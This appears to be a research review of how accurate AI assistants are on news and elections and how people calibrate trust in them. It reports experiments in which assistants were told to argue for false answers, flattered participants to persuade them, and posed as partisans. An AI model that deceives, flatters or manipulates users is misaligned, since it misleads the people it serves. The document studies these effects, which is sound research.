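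In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW, which took part in the research, describes the first figure, 45%, as the share of cases in which assistants "misrepresent news content". That description is too strong, since an answer can report a story correctly and still fail for poor attribution. The share of answers with major accuracy problems was less than half as large. The markers also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences, and the products they tested are now more than a year old. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

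A more recent test gave much better results. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, using same-day reports from six regional BBC services in six languages. Six models answered them with their companies' own web search switched on.

| Model | Correct answers |
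|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (older and smaller) | 69.0% |

Multiple-choice tests overstate the models' accuracy. When Suzgun and colleagues also had the models write their own answers to one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. With web search off, models still chose the right option 51% to 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, so background knowledge and the wording of the options evidently helped a good deal.

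However, some of the answers counted as errors were not false. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the models used English-language sources that gave 10–12%. In about a third of all errors, the model found a relevant source with different details, and in another 39% it found nothing useful. Models seldom misread the right page once they had found it. This dependence on search probably explains much of the gap in accuracy between Hindi (79%) and the other five languages (89% to 91%).

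These results conflict less with the EBU's than they seem to, because Suzgun and colleagues marked single facts and the EBU's journalists marked whole answers. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. About 18% of such answers would therefore contain an error, which is close to the fifth in which the EBU found major accuracy problems.

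The models did much worse when a question contained a small error. Suzgun and colleagues altered details of real events in their questions, as a user with a poor memory might, and accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the model. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### Accuracy on elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several audits of voting information, where an error can make someone lose their vote. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the research organisation the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June on questions about ten states. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate,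 Outdated Election Information*, report tests of seven platforms, with questions copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

Their failure rates run from 0% to 90%.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
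|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual claim that official state sources contradict | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English questions | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English questions | Outdated, inaccurate or missing something a voter needs | 29% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, October sample on voting rules | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
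| Forum AI, questions about elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, questions about elections | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of this range comes from differing definitions. De la Fuente and colleagues' two figures describe the same answers, but the higher one also counts those that were correct but incomplete, such as answers that left out a required step. Forum AI's 90% combines three kinds of failure, so it does not mean that 90% of answers are false. One of Forum AI's experts nevertheless writes in Anchorchange that the tools get facts wrong "nearly every time".

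The zero is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Accuracy may well have improved since an earlier round in autumn 2025, when States United found errors in 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. But in February, partway through the second round, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with bare lists of links, which make no claims and so can't contain false ones. At least 79 of the 402 responses in that round were such lists. ChatGPT's answers could also be free of errors but of little use, because 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor left somebody out.

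The product matters at least as much as the definition. In the October sample, one in three of Claude's answers on voting rules was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If all seven platforms answered equally often, the other four averaged about 7%. No company leads on every test. Grok 4 came second on the BBC questions, with 95%, but its successor Grok 4.3 gave accurate and complete answers to only 66% of de la Fuente and colleagues' voting questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 came fifth on the BBC questions, while GPT-5.5 came first on voting, with 89%. Some of this reflects changes between versions, but accuracy on breaking news is a poor guide to accuracy on voting.

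Auditors often test slightly different versions of AI assistants from the ones the public uses. De la Fuente and colleagues chose the models that each company offers free by default, but reached five of the six through developer interfaces. They warn that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer apps. One visible difference, noted by States United, is that Claude's app answers election questions under a banner directing users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with local voting information. A user who followed the banner would be better off than the raw error rate suggests.

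Companies' safeguards do not always work either. Schaul and Duncan describe a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Both companies had arranged to receive trusted election information. Many of the errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated.

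Assistants are better at rejecting political rumours than at answering the altered BBC questions. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about topics such as voting machines and noncitizen voters, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4% of the time. The most likely explanation for the difference is that journalists and officials have publicly refuted the famous rumours many times, whereas nobody has published a correction of a detail that one user has just misremembered.

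The usual alternative to an AI assistant is a search engine, which also makes mistakes. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked about three-quarters of the false narratives. One expert told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with an ordinary search engine "would be ecstatic". The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have sent voters to a search engine rather than an AI tool, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate. He said they would ideally draw on a verified database rather than the whole internet.

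### Restricting an assistant to chosen sources

An Icelandic experiment shows the advantages and disadvantages of such a database. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested the University of Iceland's public information service on the European Union before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume membership talks. The service used Google's Gemini models to answer 287 questions twice. In one version, the software searched only an archive of about 670 expert-written, editor-approved articles. In the other, the model searched the open web. Five experts then scored the answers and separately flagged any source they thought unfit.

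Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they checked (35%), usually because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the archive's articles far less often, and only for being out of date. But the archive dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the events of 2026, whereas the open web nearly always had something. When the archive had nothing, the model returned a message that it could not answer.

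Which version serves people better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In an invented example, the archive version answers 58 of 100 questions correctly and 2 wrongly and declines 40, while the web version answers 80 correctly and 15 wrongly and declines 5. The web version gives 22 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer probably doesn't do that much harm when the question is about the history of Norway's relations with the EU, but it easily could when the question is about a registration deadline.

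The two versions also fail in different ways. A user can see when the archive version has declined to answer, and can look elsewhere. When the web version relied on a bad source, its answer was as fluent and relevant as when it relied on a good one, so users could not tell from the writing that the source was bad. Suzgun and colleagues similarly found no clear relationship between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right.

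Einarsson and colleagues tried a compromise in which the model could search the web but was told to prefer a list of trusted sites. This raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. It seems that a service can control which sources an assistant uses only by restricting the search itself. Someone must then decide which sources to allow, and Einarsson and colleagues are reluctant to give a public body that power over a contested political question.

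### Whether trust matches accuracy

Only 20% of people worldwide trust news from chatbots, yet most answers in most of these audits were right. At face value, people seem to trust assistants too little. Some of this distrust may have little to do with accuracy. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think so, and someone who worries about AI taking jobs may also tell a pollster that they don't trust its news.

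Even if everyone's trust were perfectly calibrated, the 20% would not have to match an accuracy rate, because it is a share of people rather than a share of answers. A voter who knows that an assistant gets 86% of voting questions right may sensibly say that they don't trust it about voting.

Even measuring how many answers people accept would not show whether they accept the right ones. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, and 80 of its 100 users believe every answer while the other 20 believe none, the group accepts 80% of the answers, which matches the assistant's accuracy. Yet the 80 believers accept every mistake, and the other 20 reject every correct answer. A group of 100 people who all accepted only the correct answers would also accept 80%.

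The average accuracy also does not apply to any particular user. Suzgun and colleagues found an error in about one in 22 answers from Gemini 3 Flash and about one in 7 from GPT-5. Both models would have made more errors for someone asking in Hindi about a local accident. Most auditors also start a new conversation for each question, whereas many assistants remember earlier chats. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying how election answers vary between users, but they told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Companies have also replaced many of the audited models with newer ones, so even if a user's trust once matched an assistant's accuracy, it may no longer do so.

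Experience corrects users' trust only if they notice the errors. Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of the Americans who got news from chatbots said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. Some of that information may have been accurate but unwelcome, because people readily judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Users could check answers by following the links. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People tend to overstate such habits, though, and many click for more detail rather than to verify the answer.

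Mistakes by assistants may also affect trust in the broadcasters they draw on. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, found that people hold media brands directly responsible for how those brands use AI, even though 63% look to the government and independent regulators to govern it. If people also hold brands responsible for how assistants use their stories, the BBC could lose trust when a chatbot misreports one of its stories, even though the BBC had no part in the mistake.

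The pollsters did not know which answers their respondents had received, and the auditors did not study users, so neither group could tell whether a person's trust matched the accuracy of the answers. To test this, researchers have to give people answers of known accuracy and record which ones each person accepts.

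## Experiments on whether people adjust their trust to an AI system's accuracy

In experiments, people learn how reliable an AI assistant is overall mainly when somebody shows them the correct answers. They are poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on subjects they know little about.

### Learning from an assistant's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which they controlled how often an assistant was right. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest covered probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The students in the first two experiments got about half right,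 no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, even if it was false. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how many people changed their answer.

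In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each round. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, 95% of those whose assistant had always been right switched to its answer, compared with 80% of those whose assistant had been right half the time and 61% of those whose assistant had always been wrong. These figures are rough because each group had only 37 to 44 people. The 61%, for example, has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Of the differences between groups, only the one between 95% and 61% is statistically significant.

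Even so, 61% is surprisingly high. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results. This gives an assistant that has been wrong four times out of four an estimated 1 in 6 chance of being right next time. There were only two options, so by this estimate the one it advised against was the better choice. The students had noticed the errors, since they rated this assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still followed its advice.

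Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The assistant's record now made no difference: 90% switched if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time and 89% if it had always been wrong.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. The students were also harder to persuade this time, because the fifth question was the one each had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students changed their answer after a conversation.

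| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

When the students got feedback, they clearly adjusted to the assistant's record. Without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded slightly more students than the consistently right one, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

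Adjusting trust to accuracy also has a drawback, because a good record makes people more likely to accept everything an assistant tells them, including its occasional errors. The students in the 67% all had the right answer and gave it up because a previously accurate assistant misled them. The feedback had shown that the assistant was right four times out of four, while two of the students' own four confident answers were wrong. Following the assistant was therefore the better bet, since by Laplace's rule of succession it had a 5 in 6 chance of being right and the students had a 3 in 6 chance.

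Students without feedback resisted some of the false claims. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they changed their answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. Yet they were no more sceptical of the consistently wrong assistant afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

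This resistance depended on how confident people initially were in their answer. Across all four experiments, among people who were 90% confident, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. Among those who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People probably ask assistants mostly about things they are unsure of, where they are least able to recognise a false answer.

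People often judge a source by whether it agrees with them. The experiments also removed this clue by having the assistant agree with each student in exactly two of the first four rounds, whether or not it was accurate. Outside the experiments, people who know something about a subject could learn a little about an assistant's accuracy from how often it agrees with them, unless it is sycophantic.

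People's reports of their own trust only partly fit these results. Of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some apparently lost trust only when the survey showed them an example of a hallucination, which was a kind of feedback. About 11% said they trusted an assistant less when more was at stake. The survey did not measure whether they relied on it less, and most of the students in Experiment 1 followed even an assistant they rated as unreliable.

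### Comparisons with hints and human advisers

Some students in Experiment 3 had no conversation with the assistant and saw only a single line giving the correct answer according to the "LLM Assistant". Overall, 17% of them switched in the fifth round, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Among those given feedback, 25% followed the hint when earlier hints had always been right, and 6% did when earlier hints had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

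People also learned from the past accuracy of a bare hint, so they may have treated the assistant's past accuracy as a simple statistic rather than coming to trust the assistant as they would a person. Conversation made the advice more persuasive whether or not the assistant had been reliable.

Experiment 4 compared an assistant with human advisers. Each of the 263 decision-makers, adults recruited online, had either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, and saw the correct answer after each round. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four rounds. Across all five rounds, people's final answers matched the assistant's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the first round, before the adviser had any record, 83% of people switched to the assistant's answer when it disagreed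 with theirs, and 50% switched to the human's.

The record then mattered more for the assistant than for human advisers. In the fifth round, 90% switched if the assistant had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and the researchers told them which side to argue for. Even when they were arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the assistant. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the assistant's. We therefore can't infer from this experiment whether people would trust an assistant more than a doctor or an experienced journalist.

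In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans identical information, presented either as AI-generated or as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the information less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had produced it. The difference in trust was less robust than the difference in willingness to share.

Jones and colleagues also looked at which features of the conversations were associated with successful persuasion. When the assistant flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would switch were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for several features of the participant's opening message. An increase of that size would raise a 70% chance of switching to about 85%. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the assistant may have flattered people who already seemed likely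 to agree. Flattery is also unlikely to be the main reason the assistants were persuasive. GPT-5 used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still very persuasive.

None of the 30 questions was political, and Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results apply to subjects on which people hold strong views tied to their identity. A voter might reject an argument about immigration from an assistant they would believe about billiard balls, or accept a false claim more readily because it favours their party. Another limitation is that the researchers told the assistant to mislead people, whereas most errors in ordinary use are unintended. An assistant that had made a mistake might defend it less skilfully, or abandon it when the user objected.

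### AI fact-checkers and political headlines

Experiments with AI fact-checkers use real political news. In an early one, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact checks by people. The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. When participants had to view ChatGPT's fact checks, it fell by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance.

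ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 of the other true headlines false and 13 "unsure". *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, counts "unsure" as incorrect, which gives an accuracy of 52%. The human fact checks had helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

Participants changed their beliefs in response to ChatGPT's fact checks. Their belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT wrongly labelled those headlines false, and their belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when its verdict was unsure. The poor result seems to have been due more to the quality of the fact checks than to people ignoring them.

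A newer model with web search did much better. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in total, using chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated it again. The chatbots gave the correct verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust in each experiment.

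| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines, Experiment 1 | True headlines, Experiment 2 | False headlines, Experiment 1 | False headlines, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts from a chatbot changed people's trust in headlines in both experiments. When a chatbot called a false headline true, trust rose less than half as much as when it correctly confirmed a true one, so people showed some discernment. They showed none when a chatbot called a true headline false. Trust then fell further than it did after a correct debunking, perhaps because people trusted true headlines more to begin with. Inconclusive verdicts mostly lowered trust, even in true headlines, though the effect on true headlines differed between the experiments.

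People can still benefit from a fact-checker whose errors they fail to notice. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and always gives a definite verdict. Using the figures from the first experiment, the average change would be:

true headlines: 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = +0.74

false headlines: 0.9 × (−0.78) + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.66

The gap between trust in true and false headlines would therefore grow by 1.4 points. By the same calculation, the benefit would disappear if accuracy fell to about 45%. These estimates are rough, because chatbots may make most of their errors on headlines that people also find difficult. Some participants may also have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it.

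He and colleagues gave each chatbot a political slant by restricting its news searches to left-leaning or right-leaning outlets and instructing it to reflect that outlook. Both versions were also supposed to consult fact-checking sites where possible. Most participants recognised the slant, but it made little difference to how far they followed the verdicts. The main exception was for true headlines that clashed with the participant's politics. Correct verdicts on these headlines raised trust less when the chatbot's politics seemed far from the participant's than when they seemed only moderately different.

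When participants chose their own chatbot in the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Political differences thus influenced which source people chose more than how they responded to it, as may also have happened in the Turkish news experiment. But both chatbots were usually right, so we cannot infer from these results how people would respond to a chatbot whose slant regularly led it to false verdicts.

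### Uncertainty and length

If people seldom learn whether an answer was right, they have to judge it by what they can see, such as how confident it sounds or whether it has links. A useful cue helps people trust right answers more than wrong ones, while other cues only raise or lower trust in every answer, right or wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured discrimination as the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50% and perfect discrimination 100%. A cue that adds 10 points to a person's confidence in every answer leaves this figure unchanged.

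They measured calibration separately. They grouped answers by how confident people were in them and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average difference, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share right|)

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 of an assistant's answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 50% are right. Their calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each group, which is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. A person can have a low error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, because they can give every answer a confidence equal to the assistant's average accuracy.

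The 301 participants read answers from three language models and estimated the chance that each was right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, scoring 75% to 78%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The internal probabilities evidently contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

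Expressing uncertainty in words can convey some of a model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. When the researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, both discrimination and calibration were better than with ordinary explanations.

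This was a simulation based on selected ratings, not a test of an assistant that expressed its real confidence. It also did not make people's own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not provide a better one. Outside an experiment, people could look for a better answer elsewhere.

Coloured highlighting has had less consistent effects. Li and Aral tested it on AI answers to nine questions, most about political issues such as gun control and immigration. Highlighting only the passages in which the model had low confidence lowered trust. Highlighting high-confidence passages as well also lowered trust, but by less. They did not compare right and wrong answers, so this result concerns only the overall level of trust.

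In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions, and half the answers were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer and separate scores for each step of the reasoning did not, but both made people less confident in their own answers. The scores for each step also made people less likely to check the answer on the web. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. One reason may be that the models were often confident when they were wrong, so the displays gave people poor information.

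In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long explanations did not help people recognise errors, since the discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links in the same experiment. They gave 308 people answers to difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half the answers were right. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column of the table is calculated from the experiment's results and assumes that people would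 respond the same way to a more accurate assistant.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy, assistant right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy, assistant right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

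People agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones when the answers came without an explanation or links. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible.

**Explanations** mainly increased reliance. They raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5. They also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) similarly found that people given AI explanations or retrieved passages were too confident in their wrong judgements. People given explanations were less confident than those given retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

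In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links helped people tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. But when the assistant was right 90% of the time, explanations helped people more than links did, because agreeing with the assistant was then usually correct. The best cue therefore depends partly on how accurate the assistant is.

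People opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that included links. If opening links caused the whole 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers, it changed people's minds roughly a third of the times they did it. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked pages.

Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages, but links can also raise trust when they are invalid or irrelevant. In Li and Aral's experiment, references increased trust by about the same amount whether or not they were valid, and the increase was larger among Democrats than among Republicans. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, but they chose whether to check, so some may already have been suspicious. Links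 therefore seem to help people recognise errors only if they lead to relevant pages that people read.

Contradictions within an explanation can also reveal an error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer said that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was a good sign of an error. But only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

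## Experiments on AI conversations and political division

Most of the experiments on whether people adjust their trust to an assistant's accuracy were not about politics, and none measured whether people ended up further apart. Other researchers have had people discuss subjects such as immigration, gun control or taxes with a chatbot, then measured how extreme, hostile or well informed they were. They usually measured this within minutes of a single conversation.

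### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it favours the other party. They asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants agreed with at least one of these claims and discussed one of them with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. Each conversation ended after three messages from each side.

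Before the conversation began, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random. One was blank, and another had a general caution that AI systems can be biased. On the third, Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, while Democrats read that it leaned right. The fourth added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. The facts were all true, so the researchers could make the same product look left-wing or right-wing by choosing which ones to mention.

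On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen, by 0.93 among those who read the partisan warning and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The warning that mentioned Altman made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive (margin of error 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who abandoned the claim completely from 34% to 22%. The general caution made no detectable difference.

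Everyone in this experiment had the conversation, so the difference between 1.20 and 0.86 measures how much its effect depended on what people thought of the source. The claim about moderation requires this interaction, and the researchers produced it by assigning the warnings at random. Ideally, another group would have read the warning without having the conversation, to check whether facts about Altman alone can change someone's mind about tax cuts, but that seems unlikely.

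Lower trust may not be the whole explanation. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and they were no more dismissive of ChatGPT. If they had only thought it less reliable, they would have had little reason to make the effort. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning gave people a partisan motive to resist. After the conversation, general trust in AI chatbots was only 0.10 standard deviations lower among people who had read the strongest warning, so the impression that ChatGPT was on the other political side probably mattered more than trust in AI in general.

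DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested whether the effect of the warnings depended on prior trust. Before the warnings, participants had rated from 0 to 4 how much they trusted chatbots to give them reliable information. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the effect varied with these ratings. They did not test whether ChatGPT persuades trusting people more in the first place.

The analysis could also have missed a large difference, since detecting an interaction requires a much larger sample than detecting an average effect. Even if the strongest warning had three times as much effect in one half of the sample as in the other (0.51 points against 0.17), when split into more and less trusting halves, the difference would only just have been statistically significant.

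The experiment measured belief in a mistaken claim immediately after the conversation, not polarisation, but the result suggests how distrust on one side could create disagreement. If a Democrat and a Republican held the same mistaken belief equally strongly, and only the Republican had heard that ChatGPT was biased against Republicans, the Democrat's agreement would fall by 1.20 points after the conversation and the Republican's by 0.86, leaving them 0.34 points apart. Among participants who saw the blank screen, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

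### Chatbots that pose as partisans

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* reports a September 2025 experiment in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their opinion and discussed it with GPT-4.1 in up to four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's opinion. The table uses the version that supported the participant's party and agreed with the participant as the baseline for the other three.

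| Chatbot | Affective polarisation (gap in degrees) | Satisfaction with the conversation (1 to 5) | Trust in AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
| Other party, agreed | −5 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

Of the four chatbots, the agreeable one left participants both the most trusting of AI and the most polarised. We would expect the opposite if trust in the AI reduced hostility. However, every participant had a political conversation, so there is no neutral group to show whether the agreeable chatbot increased trust and polarisation or the other three reduced them.

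The chatbots also narrowed the gap in different ways. The opponent who agreed made people feel about 4 degrees warmer towards the other party. The fellow supporter who disagreed mainly made people feel cooler towards their own party, which lowers the polarisation score without creating much goodwill between the parties. This chatbot's effect was statistically significant only among Democrats.

When 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey at least four weeks later, the differences in affective polarisation were no longer detectable. The clearest remaining effect was that people who had talked to a dissenting member of their own party still thought the party's supporters were further from their own view.

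### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can also oppose someone's views without claiming to belong to a party. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in early 2025. Participants rated four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, and then discussed with GPT-4o-mini the issue on which their view was most extreme. Some chatbots gave blunt counterarguments, while others argued more gently, acknowledging the participant's view and asking questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

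People who heard the chatbot's counterarguments, whether blunt or gentle with questions, ended with less extreme opinions than the control group. The difference was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (the midpoint) to 5 (either extreme), and it did not detectably depend on which approach the chatbot used.

The chatbot's manner did matter for affective polarisation. Participants used a feeling thermometer to rate people who disagreed with them about the issue. Those who had talked to the gentle, questioning chatbot warmed by 0.23 standard deviations more than the control group and 0.55 more than those who had talked to the blunt one. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have moderated people's opinions while making them colder towards their opponents. Hruschka and Appel took all these measurements right after the conversation.

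The second experiment also tested whether people's attitudes to AI changed the effect of the conversations on their opinions. The researchers had expected the conversations to work better on people with a favourable view of AI, but found no sign of this (p = 0.43, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 43% of the time). This tests moderation more directly than DiGiuseppe and Robison's analysis by prior trust, because the control group had no political conversation. But with only about 175 people in each group, a difference in the effect between people with favourable and unfavourable attitudes would have had to be roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be detected, which is larger than the average effect. A general opinion of AI is also not the same as trust in a particular chatbot.

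Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that a chatbot persuaded Americans to take more moderate positions on support for Ukraine. It lowered ideological polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still present a month later. Walter's second experiment, which was about immigration, compared a chatbot, a fixed text and people with a financial incentive to persuade. Each reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points.

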